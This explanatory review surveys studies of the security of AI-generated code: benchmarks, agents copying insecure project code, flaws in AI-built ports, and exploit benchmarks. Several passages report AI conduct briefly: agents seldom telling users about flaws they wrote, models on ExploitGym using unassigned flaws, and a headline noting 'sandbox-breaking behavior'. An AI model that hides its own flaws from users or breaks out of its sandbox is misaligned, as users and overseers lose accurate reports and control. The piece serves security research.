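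Some researchers deliberately look for the risky requests. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, had a language model write ordinary Python tasks for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and removed any mention of attacks. They kept tasks for which the tested model's code triggered the scanner Semgrep. To find more, they repeatedly reworded a request *x* into a new one *x*′ and moved to the new request with probability

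min(1, *p*(*x*′) / *p*(*x*)),

where *p* is the estimated share of programs that the scanner flags. If the current request leads to flagged code 30% of the time and the new one 60%, the search always moves. In the opposite direction, it moves half the time. This keeps the search among requests that cause trouble while still allowing variety. The formula treats all fluent requests as equally likely to come from a user, so it contains no information about how often people make them.

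On 250 risky requests held out from this search, models wrote flagged code 23% of the time on average, even when the prompt asked for secure production code. Einstein and colleagues also examined 203 real Python tasks from recorded sessions with coding agents. In 22 of them (11%), the scanner found a new problem after the agent's changes. Both figures count scanner alarms, not exploits. They come from different agents and kinds of code, so the choice of requests may not explain the whole difference.

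*RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) selects requests based on how particular models respond to them. A program combines up to three of 12 risky activities, such as reading files and running system commands, into 298 possible tasks. It keeps a request only if a small model can write working code for it and a scanner flags the code that GPT-4o-mini writes. If the scanner finds nothing, another model rewrites the request to encourage riskier choices without mentioning security. Only four of the 101 requests kept had needed this rewrite.

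The scanner Bandit raised no alarms on 9.9% and 5.0% of the programs that two other small models wrote for these requests. For 176 rejected requests, the figures were 29.6% and 27.3%. The selection program had rejected those requests because they were too hard for the small model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the vulnerability filter alone. It does show how much the selection of requests can change a score when the models stay the same. The process also misses any flaw that the scanner misses. Missing authorization, the flaw in the file-sharing service, never appears among the findings. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues built the set to test defences, where a high rate of flawed code is useful, not to estimate how often users receive flawed code.

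*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead chose 2,700 cases by the source of the risk, which could be ambiguous requirements, missing information about how the program will run, or conflicts between security and functionality. *Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that demands for convenience can also lead a model to omit protections it would otherwise include.

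### What "by default" has to specify

A score for security by default means little without the exact prompt and an account of how the designers chose the requests. The reminder run shows that one sentence in the prompt can almost double a score. A benchmark meant to estimate everyday risk also needs requests in roughly the proportions in which people make them, while one meant to compare defences can use mostly risky requests.

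The harness's instructions are also part of the prompt. Wu and colleagues left the default system prompts of Claude Code and Codex in place, and a harness may add its own security instructions. Einstein and colleagues reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48% by changing only the system prompt, though they used the same scanner to guide the change and score the result. In Flood's study, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own and 78.7% in the Codex app. The exact gain is doubtful because of the detectors, but the gap is much larger than the usual difference between identical runs. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the harness's version and full instructions.

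Designers also have to decide who they expect to write the requests and use the finished program. The engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* left out security because they expected to review the code later. The owner of the file-sharing service has no such plan. A missing login may be harmless in a program that one person runs on a laptop, but not in this service, which strangers will be able to reach over the internet.

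Finally, a benchmark needs a list of the policies a builder should infer, with the evidence for each. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) recommends turning recurring implicit requirements, such as checking permissions on the server, into rules a harness can verify. For the file-sharing service, the list would include the ownership rule but leave out access for accountants unless the request mentioned it. The expert review of Wu and colleagues' specifications doesn't establish that a reader could infer the missing rule. Designers could test this by giving only the request to several independent engineers and asking which rules they would enforce. They could then run each task once with the rule unstated and once with it written out, to see whether an agent missed the rule or could not implement it.

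## What changes when the system is large and already has code in it?

A large program can be insecure even if every function in it passes its own security tests. In the file-sharing service, the ownership check has to run wherever a customer can reach a file, including the download link, the preview, the search results and the ZIP export. If the preview lacks the check, strangers can read files through it, even if the download code checks ownership correctly.

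Suppose a program has *m* entry points, and an agent protects each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it protects all of them is *p*ᵐ. With *p* = 0.99 and *m* = 42, about the number of operations in a *BackendForge* task, that chance is 66%. With 400 entry points it is about 2%. Programmers usually avoid this problem by sending every request through a single check.

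OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a user's computer, spread its security checks across separate components. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a critical blog post, calls it vibe-coded. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted the 470 security advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. OpenClaw had 15 adapters for messaging services, each with its own code for deciding whose messages to accept. A recurring mistake in these adapters was to identify senders by details that can change. An attacker could also combine flaws from three advisories, each affecting a different component and rated moderate or high on its own, to run commands on the user's computer without logging in.

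### Two sound parts and one flaw

Suppose one agent adds a gatekeeper to the file-sharing service, which sends visitors to the login page if they request an address beginning with "/admin". Another agent writes the router, which chooses the page to display. Web addresses can contain codes in place of letters, so the router turns these back into letters before it looks up the page.

Both parts pass their tests. The gatekeeper blocks "/admin", and the router finds the right page however the visitor wrote the address. But if a stranger encodes one letter of the address, the gatekeeper doesn't recognise it and lets the request through. The router then decodes the address and shows the admin page. A reviewer who read only one part would probably find nothing wrong. Decoding the address once, before either part uses it, fixes this.

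A flaw of this kind occurred in vinext, an AI-written replacement for the web framework Next.js. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026), one Cloudflare engineer built it in about a week with $1,100 of model use, and the company labels it experimental. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026), a review by a security company, found that vinext decoded addresses both before and after the login check. Next.js decodes each address once and uses the result throughout.

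Rewriting a system can also remove protections that nobody wrote down. Next.js keeps responses to requests with login details out of its shared cache, which stores recent responses for reuse with other visitors. Its developers added this rule after problems in real use, but it appears in neither the documentation nor the tests, according to the security training company PentesterLab (2026). The model developed vinext using Next.js's tests, so it left the rule out, and vinext could show one user's profile to another.

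### The same task beside secure and insecure code

Agents working on an existing project read its code and may copy its flaws. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported a test of this in which they gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

The more realistic half of the study used real C and C++ projects. Starting from the 1,507 vulnerabilities in *CyberGym*, the researchers looked for ones where the official fix changed a single function and similar code existed elsewhere in the project. They reviewed about 50 candidates by hand and kept 20, from five projects. For each, they deleted the code around the flaw and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the security requirement. They then made two copies of the project, one where the similar code was secure and one where it was insecure.

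One task comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent has to build the address of a new file on the card by adding an identifier to the folder's address. Existing code for another type of card does almost the same thing, and in the secure copy it first checks that the result will fit in memory. In one pair of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol read that code in both copies and included the check only when the existing code had it.

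Editing the similar code could have accidentally changed the target's security, so Sun and colleagues ran the exploit four times for each task. It succeeded against the original vulnerable code in both copies and failed against the official repair in both. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the code the agents wrote.

The other half of the study used 96 backend tasks, made from 24 scenarios in four web frameworks. The project already contained up to five finished neighbouring applications. The agent did not need them for its task, and the standard prompt did not mention them. This design allowed a third condition with no neighbouring applications.

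For either half, let *s*(*C*) be the share of runs that produce working, secure code in context *C*. The effect of the surrounding code is then

gap = *s*(secure context) − *s*(insecure context).

| Tasks | Comparison | Average change | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | Insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |
| Backends | Insecure neighbours instead of secure | −7.8 points | Largest −12.5 |
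| Backends | Insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Backends | Secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop on the C and C++ tasks, from 91% beside secure code to 42% beside insecure code. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra also did worse beside insecure code.

The study's abstract puts the 35.4 and 3.4 points side by side, but they have different baselines. The first is the difference between insecure and secure surrounding code, and the second is the difference between insecure surrounding code and none. Measured against secure surrounding code, the figures are 35.4 and 7.8. It makes sense that these still differ, because an agent has to read the surrounding code to complete the C and C++ tasks but can write a backend without reading the code around it.

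The evidence for the C and C++ effect is strong, but its size may differ in ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks that had a close parallel elsewhere in the project, and 20 tasks from five projects are a small sample. These tasks had no functional tests, so "working" means only that the project compiled. The backend effect is less certain. Claude Opus 5's fall of 2.1 points amounts to about six of its 288 runs. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because five neighbours had a larger effect than one when agents had instructions to follow the existing style, and neighbours with flaws that could not occur in the target application had little consistent effect.

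Sun and colleagues warn that each copied flaw can become a template for the next one, so that a project's security may steadily decline. They tested only a single step, and a simple model suggests that the decline could stop. Suppose an agent always follows one similar piece of code, chosen at random, and a share *q* of the existing pieces is secure. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, the chance that the new piece is secure is

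0.91*q* + 0.42(1 − *q*).

This equals *q* when *q* is about 0.82, so a project would drift towards 82% secure whether it started at 100% or 50%. The 82% is not a forecast, because real agents don't choose examples at random and other tasks have other rates. But copying doesn't have to keep making a project less secure, as long as agents sometimes write secure code beside insecure examples.

### What the agents did when warned and when asked

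Telling agents to follow the project's structure and code style, as many companies routinely would, can strengthen the copying. When Sun and colleagues gave this instruction, the gap on the C and C++ tasks widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points. On the backend tasks, the harm from insecure neighbouring code doubled for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points.

Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code helped, as did a general reminder to follow security best practices, but with either one the C and C++ gaps were still between 11 and 32 points. The reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score beside insecure code from 42% to 68%, while its score beside secure code reached 100%. On the backend tasks, agents told to be careful also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. They apparently relied less on all existing code, whether or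 not it was secure.

The researchers then asked three of the agents two questions, in separate conversations, about vulnerable C and C++ code the agents had written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project, which had a similar flaw.

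An explanation given afterwards is not reliable evidence of what caused a decision, but here it agrees with the experiment. The 69.9% is harder to interpret because the question prompts the agent to look for faults and all the code in this test was vulnerable, so it doesn't show how often the agents would report flaws in sound code. It does suggest that a separate review after writing could catch many copied flaws. Without such a question, the agents rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its closing message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

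### How often agents see the existing safeguard

Existing code can help an agent only if the agent finds the right part of it. Yu and colleagues designed A.S.E 2.0 to measure this. For each of their 145 tasks, two experts marked the code elsewhere in the project that enforces the security rule, such as a permission check or a function that validates input. In 74 tasks, they also found and marked code with the same weakness as the original flaw. The team then changed what the model could see while keeping the task, prompt and tests the same.

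When six models saw only the file they had to complete, their joint pass rate was 12.6%. Adding code that eleven methods selected for its usefulness to the task raised the share of working programs by at most 8.2 points and the joint pass rate by at most 3.7 points. Showing the models the marked safeguards and the path an attacker's data takes through the program raised the joint pass rate to 24.8%. That selection averaged 2,700 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Filling the prompt with about 118,000 tokens of the project gave a joint pass rate of 12.1%, no better than the single file.

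Editing one piece of the context at a time showed why. Removing one kind of safeguard from the marked selection lowered the joint pass rate by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Adding one insecure example, with the safeguards still in place, raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points. Adding the same amount of irrelevant code raised that share by only 0.6 points.

Coding agents choose what to read. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs of SWE-agent and Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. When the project contained an insecure example, they saw one in 43% to 51% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for something functional, such as a file format, and only 9% were for a security concept. Newer models may search differently.

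Agents that saw and used the safeguard had a joint pass rate of 34.5%, compared with 12.7% for those that never saw it. The agents chose what to read, so this comparison is not an experiment, but it agrees with the results of editing the context. In 41% of the runs that found a safeguard, the agent did not use it.

The code that shows which security rule applies can be far from the code being written. In a task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, models had to write the code for amending a patient's record. The project had a special permission for this, but the original version let any logged-in user do it. The code that shows which permission applies is on a different page, and the pages most similar to the missing one have no permission check. When models saw only the file they had to complete, none of their 18 attempts were secure. With the marked safeguards, 12 of 18 were secure.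 In four of the other six, the code checked the permission only after it had processed the request.

Solutions were sometimes exploitable even when the new code was correct. In 51 tasks, the official repair had also changed other files, which Yu and colleagues left vulnerable. In 14% of the working but exploitable solutions to these tasks, the new code guarded its own part properly but used an unchecked value from one of those files.

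### From ten lines to 780,000

Even in benchmarks set in large projects, agents write fairly little code. In A.S.E 2.0, the median project has 86,000 lines and the median task has ten missing lines. In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a University of Turku master's thesis, Khan (2026) had models write complete backends, which averaged 187 to 301 lines depending on the task. Wu and colleagues' largest tasks have a median of 2,480 missing lines and a limit of about 8,000.

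Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is almost a hundred times larger than that limit. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, and using the model cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, who created it.

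The Rust version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, but it still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a call that updated a development server was missing from released builds. The call was inside an assertion, which Zig runs in every build. The translation was faithful, but released builds leave out the similar Rust command and any code inside it. If the call had checked a permission, released builds would have skipped the check while tests on development builds still passed. The port also added protections. An indexing mistake copied from the Zig code now stops the program, whereas the old macOS and Linux builds could have written past the end of a list.

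Most of the known security work on the port comes from its owner. Sumner reports 11 rounds of review with Anthropic's tool, Claude Code Security, and continuous tests that feed unexpected input to Bun's parsers. An AI-generated audit by Bun (2026) counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, where the Rust compiler does not guarantee memory safety, and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. Unsafe blocks are places where memory flaws could occur, not confirmed vulnerabilities. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a public bug report from May that described a function outside those blocks that could leave a reference to invalid memory. A search for an independent security audit of the port found none.

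Two other companies reviewed vinext. Vercel, which makes Next.js, found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical, according to its chief executive, posting as rauchg. Hacktron's AI scanner produced 45 findings, of which a researcher validated 24. Many of the 24 share a cause, and a few are only code-quality problems. Both companies had an interest in finding flaws, since Vercel competes with Cloudflare and Hacktron sells the scanner, but Cloudflare fixed the reported problems.

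Security audits can also find many problems in human-written software. The security company Zellic audited the most sensitive tools in uutils, a Rust rewrite of standard Linux commands that people began long before coding agents existed. Openwall (2026) reports that the audit found 73 problems, seven of them critical, and that a second round on the remaining tools found 40 more. The reviews of vinext and uutils covered different kinds of software with different methods, so we can't use their counts to judge whether people or models write safer code.

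### What a benchmark of this size would need

The specification has to describe the whole system without revealing its defences. Wu and colleagues' experts spent 20 to 45 minutes checking the specifications for each vulnerability, or 50 to 113 hours for all 150. A port takes less work to specify because the old program and its tests already define most of the behaviour. But somebody still has to add the security rules that those tests leave out, such as the cache rule that was missing in vinext.

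Testers also need a running deployment with accounts, data and simultaneous users. Khan's scanner could not log in to any application with user roles, because only an administrator could create accounts and the scanner had no account to start with. One of the worst flaws in vinext, which could give one visitor another's login session, appeared only when several people used the site at once. Old or large projects can be hard to run. Yu and colleagues needed several person-hours to rebuild each historical environment, and rejected 41 candidates because the old code would not build. Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes and crashed Sumner's machine several times.

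To find out whether later work removes earlier protections, a benchmark would need months' worth of change requests. The agents in A.S.E 2.0 cost $0.91 to $1.41 per run, so model use for 200 similarly small changes would cost only about $180 to $280 per agent. Writing the requests would take more effort, because two agents' programs will differ after the first change and every later request has to make sense for both. Testers would also have to repeat the earlier attacks after each change to see which change removed a protection.

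The hardest part to obtain may be an agreed security policy. A program with 42 operations and four kinds of user needs 168 decisions about who may do what, before considering whose data is involved. If three engineers each spent five minutes on every decision, they would spend a combined 42 hours, and would then have to settle their disagreements. SRLabs, a security consultancy, points out that AI-written code often has no human-owned explanation of what it is meant to do, so the testers may have nobody to ask.

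Generating the programs could cost more than all of this. If five agents each attempted a project like the Bun port three times, the total would be about $2.5 million at Sumner's prices. The same 15 attempts at a project like vinext would cost about $16,500, less than half of the $38,000 that Yu and colleagues spent on their study. The model use for a benchmark of vinext's size is therefore already affordable.

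Testers can also attack the old and new versions of a port with the same exploits. If an attack works only on the new version, the rewrite introduced the flaw. The old version also provides a human baseline, which tasks built from recorded vulnerabilities lack. However, a port inherits most of its design, so testing it would show little about how securely an agent designs a large system from scratch.

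## Do models that are good at finding vulnerabilities write code without them?

A model that can find a missing bounds check in someone else's program may still omit such checks from its own code. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good at attacking software, wrote secure C and C++ code in only 42% of runs when Sun and colleagues placed insecure examples nearby. The tasks came from an attack benchmark.

### What attack benchmarks measure

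That benchmark, *CyberGym*, tests whether an agent can trigger a known flaw from a description. The targets are C and C++ programs with memory flaws, and the agent succeeds if it crashes the program. A crash proves that the flaw is real, but it doesn't by itself let an attacker read files or run commands.

The best agents solved about 20% of CyberGym's tasks in June 2025. CyberMaterial, a security news site, has since reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that OpenAI offers to about 30 partner organisations. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that a gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill. Agents also learn from the task description that there is a flaw to find. In a harder trial reported on the CyberGym project's website, agents searched the current versions of 431 projects without descriptions. GPT-4.1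 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22.

A second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can turn a known vulnerability into an attack that runs code without permission. It contains 898 vulnerabilities, each supplied with an input that already triggers the flaw. Ordinary programs account for 520 of them, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers for 185, and the core of the Linux operating system for 193. To score, an agent has to retrieve a secret value from the target that it can reach only by running unauthorized code, and an AI judge has to confirm from the logs that the agent used the assigned vulnerability.

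In results from May 2026, with two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the judge did not count many of these because the agent had used a different flaw, often one it found while studying the assigned one.

In those runs, the researchers had switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. They then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on:

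| Model | Solved without defences | Still solved with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's attacks and 83% of GPT-5.5's. Both models would probably succeed more often with more time, since Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours in a six-hour trial. Results also depend on persistence. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, because the newer model often classified a flaw as unusable early on and stopped working on it.

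Scores have risen since May. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the rise may come from different settings or specialised training. CyberMaterial's figure for GPT-5.5-Cyber is 39.5%, about three times GPT-5.5's score in May.

Contamination is a further problem. On ExploitBench, a similar test, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder, but drops this large suggest that the original scores greatly overstate what the models can do to unfamiliar software.

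### The same models as attackers and authors

OpenAI's announcement lists ExploitGym scores for five models that Compagna has also tested on the SusVibes tasks, in which agents rewrite Python features that once had a vulnerability:

| Model | ExploitGym score | Joint pass rate on SusVibes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 20.1% |
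| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 32.4% |

Opus 5 is the weakest attacker of the five models, yet it writes secure code more often than two of the others. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order. A correlation at least this high would occur by chance about 18% of the time (in 21 of the 120 possible orderings), so the table doesn't show whether the two skills go together.

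The order also depends on how Compagna scores the tasks. The table counts repairs that a model remembered from training as failures. If they counted as successes, Opus 5 would score 46.4%, Fable 5.1 41.3% and Astra 34.1%, the reverse of their order as attackers. Adding an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, instead raises the correlation to 0.77. It scored 1.7% on ExploitGym in May and 8.4% on SusVibes in Claude Code. But newer models tend to be better at most things, so a comparison across generations would show a correlation even if skill at attacking didn't help models write secure code.

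The joint pass rate also makes the comparison harder because it combines security with the ability to write working code. According to Endor Labs, Fable 5 produced working code for 59.8% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 for 87.2%. The joint rate nearly doubled between the two models, but the share of working code that was secure rose only from 33% to 43%.

Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 have scores on Wu and colleagues' 450 tasks. Their joint pass rates, 24.7% and 25.1%, are too close to rank the two models.

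Sun and colleagues call attack benchmarks "orthogonal to the security of generated code". Their experiments show that models that are good at attacking software can still write insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also varied widely with the surrounding code, and a fixed attack score couldn't predict that variation. But the researchers didn't compare attack scores with secure rates across models, so the two could still be loosely related.

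A better test would have a model attack a program containing a *CyberGym* vulnerability and, in a separate session, write the missing code for that part of the program. If the model avoided the flaws it could find more often than the ones it couldn't, that would be some evidence that skill at finding vulnerabilities carries over to writing secure code. The test would need several models, because some flaws may be easy for any model to both find and avoid. Sun and colleagues found that the official repair changes a single function for 804 of the 1,507 vulnerabilities, so there are many candidates, but turning them into writing tasks took considerable manual work.

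### Why the skills might not transfer

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and still write vulnerable code, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw while an author has to avoid them all. Suppose a model recognises any given danger 80% of the time, independently of the others. In a program with three flaws, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. When it writes a program with ten places where a flaw could arise, it gets all ten right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

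The attacker is also told to look for a flaw, whereas a model given an ordinary request, such as building an upload page, has to identify the security risks unprompted while making the page work. Repair tests fall somewhere in between, because the model has to write secure code but is told to look for a security bug. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and patch such bugs. In November, GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.86%.

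Attack benchmarks also cover a narrow range of flaws. Exploiting the missing ownership check in the file-sharing service doesn't crash the program or run the attacker's code, so neither *CyberGym* nor ExploitGym would count it. In Wu and colleagues' results, agents did best on memory safety, which *CyberGym* covers, and worst on information exposure, which it doesn't. This could mean that attack training carries over somewhat to writing secure code, but it could equally be because bounds checks are a routine part of programming.

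The best hint that security training carries over to writing code comes secondhand. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, a blog post from the software company Vellum, reports Google's claim that demanding cybersecurity training contributed to the model's gains in coding and reasoning. If so, security training can improve a model's programming in general, but the claim doesn't cover whether the resulting programs are more secure.

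### Knowing the rules and following them

Patir and colleagues studied a simpler kind of security knowledge than attacking skill. Their framework, KAUGE, measures what a model knows about secure coding separately from what it does when it writes code. They had a language model turn 456 published rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The rules came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, and from the CERT coding standards for C and C++. One question describes an endpoint that returns another user's profile without a permission check, and the model has to choose whether the cause is unsanitized input or a missing authorization check. A model that answers correctly has identified the same kind of flaw as the one in the file-sharing service.

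The four main models scored between 93% and 97% on the OWASP questions, but did much worse when they had to write code. On *BaxBench*, 34.2% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's web applications both worked and withstood the exploits. The figure for Qwen2.5-14B was only 3.8%, although it scored 95.5% on the OWASP questions.

Patir and colleagues subtract one score from the other and report an average gap of 72.9 points on *BaxBench*. The size of the gap means little because the two scores measure different things. A question points the model to the problem and gives it a few answers to choose from, whereas an application requires many correct decisions and has to run. Most of the applications Qwen2.5-14B wrote did not work, regardless of whether they were secure.

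The researchers also compared knowledge with joint pass rates across ten models. The rank correlation was 0.71 on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks, and 0.63 on BaxBench. The BaxBench correlation was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.056).

These correlations depend on the three models with the lowest overall knowledge scores, CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and PurpCodeRL. The other seven scored between 90.1% and 92.3%. Among those seven, the published figures give a correlation of only 0.14 on CWEval and 0.07 on *BaxBench*. For example, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-14B had knowledge scores of 90.5% and 90.6%, but their joint pass rates on *BaxBench* were 34.9% and 3.8%. The questions can hardly separate models with such similar scores. When the team checked 100 of the questions by hand, the reference answer was correct for 93.

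The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that models with poor knowledge of the rules also write poor code. It has little bearing on the strongest models, because the ten it tested were all small or old. Two were retrained versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and none appears in the ExploitGym results above.

### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or the wrong reward

A model that does well on such questions may write insecure code because it lacks particular knowledge that the task requires. Wu and colleagues favour this explanation, and KAUGE offers some support for it. On the C and C++ rules, all four models did worst at explaining why breaking a rule creates a vulnerability. In one coding task, SafeCoder, a version of Qwen2.5-14B with security training, had to write code that stopped visitors from inserting line breaks into part of a web response. Its code checked that the text used a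 valid encoding, but text with line breaks can pass that check. The model applied the general rule to validate input but lacked the knowledge of what to check for.

In other cases, a model writes flaws that it is able to recognise or avoid. Adding one sentence about security almost doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate on Wu and colleagues' tasks, and agents in Sun and colleagues' tests usually recognised the flaws they had just written. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini also did much better on the short tasks inside the Codex harness than outside it.

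Giving a model the relevant rules is not always enough, however. When Patir and colleagues added them to the prompt, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 points, but fewer programs worked, and the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell by 1.1 points. The models had trouble adding the defences without breaking the program.

The third explanation is that training may not reward secure code. If a developer rewards a model only when its code passes functional tests, adding an ownership check that no test covers earns no extra reward, and a strict check may even reduce the reward by making a test fail. This would explain why a model doesn't use its knowledge of vulnerabilities when it writes code, so the second and third explanations can both be true.

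None of these studies tests the reward explanation directly. The closest evidence comes from PurpCodeRL, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained with reinforcement learning aimed at security. Its joint pass rate on the short tasks fell from 41.2% to 30.3%, mostly because fewer of its programs worked. A security reward can evidently do harm if it weakens a model's general programming ability. Patir and colleagues recommend rewarding code only when it passes both the functional tests and the exploits.

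Testers could check, task by task, whether a model that wrote vulnerable code lacked the relevant security knowledge or failed to use it. In a new session, they would show the model its vulnerable programs mixed with secure ones and ask which were vulnerable. The secure programs are needed because a model that reports a flaw in everything would otherwise look knowledgeable. If the model recognises a flaw, it had the knowledge and failed to apply it. For each flaw it misses, testers would add the exact rule for avoiding it to the original request and run the request again. If the model then succeeds, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it still fails, the difficulty lies in writing the defence.

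Testing the reward explanation requires control over training. A developer could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding the first when its code passes functional tests and the second when its code also withstands hidden exploits. Both copies would then write code for requests that don't mention security and that risk weaknesses absent from the training tasks. If the second copy wrote more secure code while both scored the same on knowledge questions, the reward would be the likely cause.

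### What developers publish

Developers' own reports focus on offensive capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists four evaluations of cyber capability: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Its chapter on general capabilities includes many coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode, but none of the secure-code benchmarks discussed so far. The card has a section called "Secure and defensive coding", but Anthropic places it under the coverage of its safeguards, not among the capability evaluations. Pogorelec (2026) covered the November release of Mythos 5.2 under the headline *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, which again emphasized the model's skill at finding flaws.

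OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has five rows of cybersecurity scores, including the two versions of ExploitBench, and six rows of coding scores. None of the eleven rows measures how well the model's code resists attack. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reported testing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on *CyberGym* and on an internal evaluation of finding severe vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence of an imbalance in what developers test, because the model is specialised for security work.

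Developers have a good reason to measure attacking skill first, because they need attack scores to decide before release how strictly to isolate and monitor a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tightened both measures for Astra because it was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Developers may also test the security of generated code without publishing the results.

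Still, customers can't infer those results from the attack scores. The owner of the file-sharing service can find Astra's ExploitGym score in OpenAI's announcement, but has to get Astra's joint pass rate from Endor Labs.

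## How does AI-written software in use compare with software written by people?

The scores so far come from code that models wrote for a test. Researchers have also looked for vulnerabilities in AI-written software that people use, by auditing applications on the public internet and tracing published vulnerabilities to the tools that wrote the code. Both methods have found many flaws, but neither includes a matching group of human-written programs.

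### An audit of 200 applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* covers software made by vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want and an agent writes nearly all the code. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. Removing tutorials and very small or very large projects left 38,078.

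Such a trace shows only that somebody used the tool at some point. The researchers therefore checked each project's commits, the saved sets of changes that make up its history. Agents often sign their commits, for example by listing Claude as a co-author. A project counted as vibe-coded if an agent had signed the first commit and was responsible for at least 90% of the commits and at least 90% of the lines of code. In projects below that threshold, the researchers still found substantial parts that people had written. The rule left 9,041 applications. It misses projects whose owners turned the signatures off, and it counts code that a person corrected before committing it as the agent's work.

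The median application had 8,254 lines of code, and its first and last commits were about eight days apart. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were online. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the 984.

Four AI auditors then read each application's code. Two used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two used GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex. Each pair worked from two different sets of security instructions.

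| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from the four auditors | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that people had introduced | 2,125 |
| After another agent traced each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site | 1,287 |
| After two researchers independently confirmed each flaw | 1,186 |

The last two steps removed 44% of the distinct findings. Without them, the AI auditors' count of vulnerabilities would have been almost 80% too high.

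Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those 182 was six. The researchers rated 66% of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The most common class was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. The missing ownership check in the file-sharing service is an example of this class.

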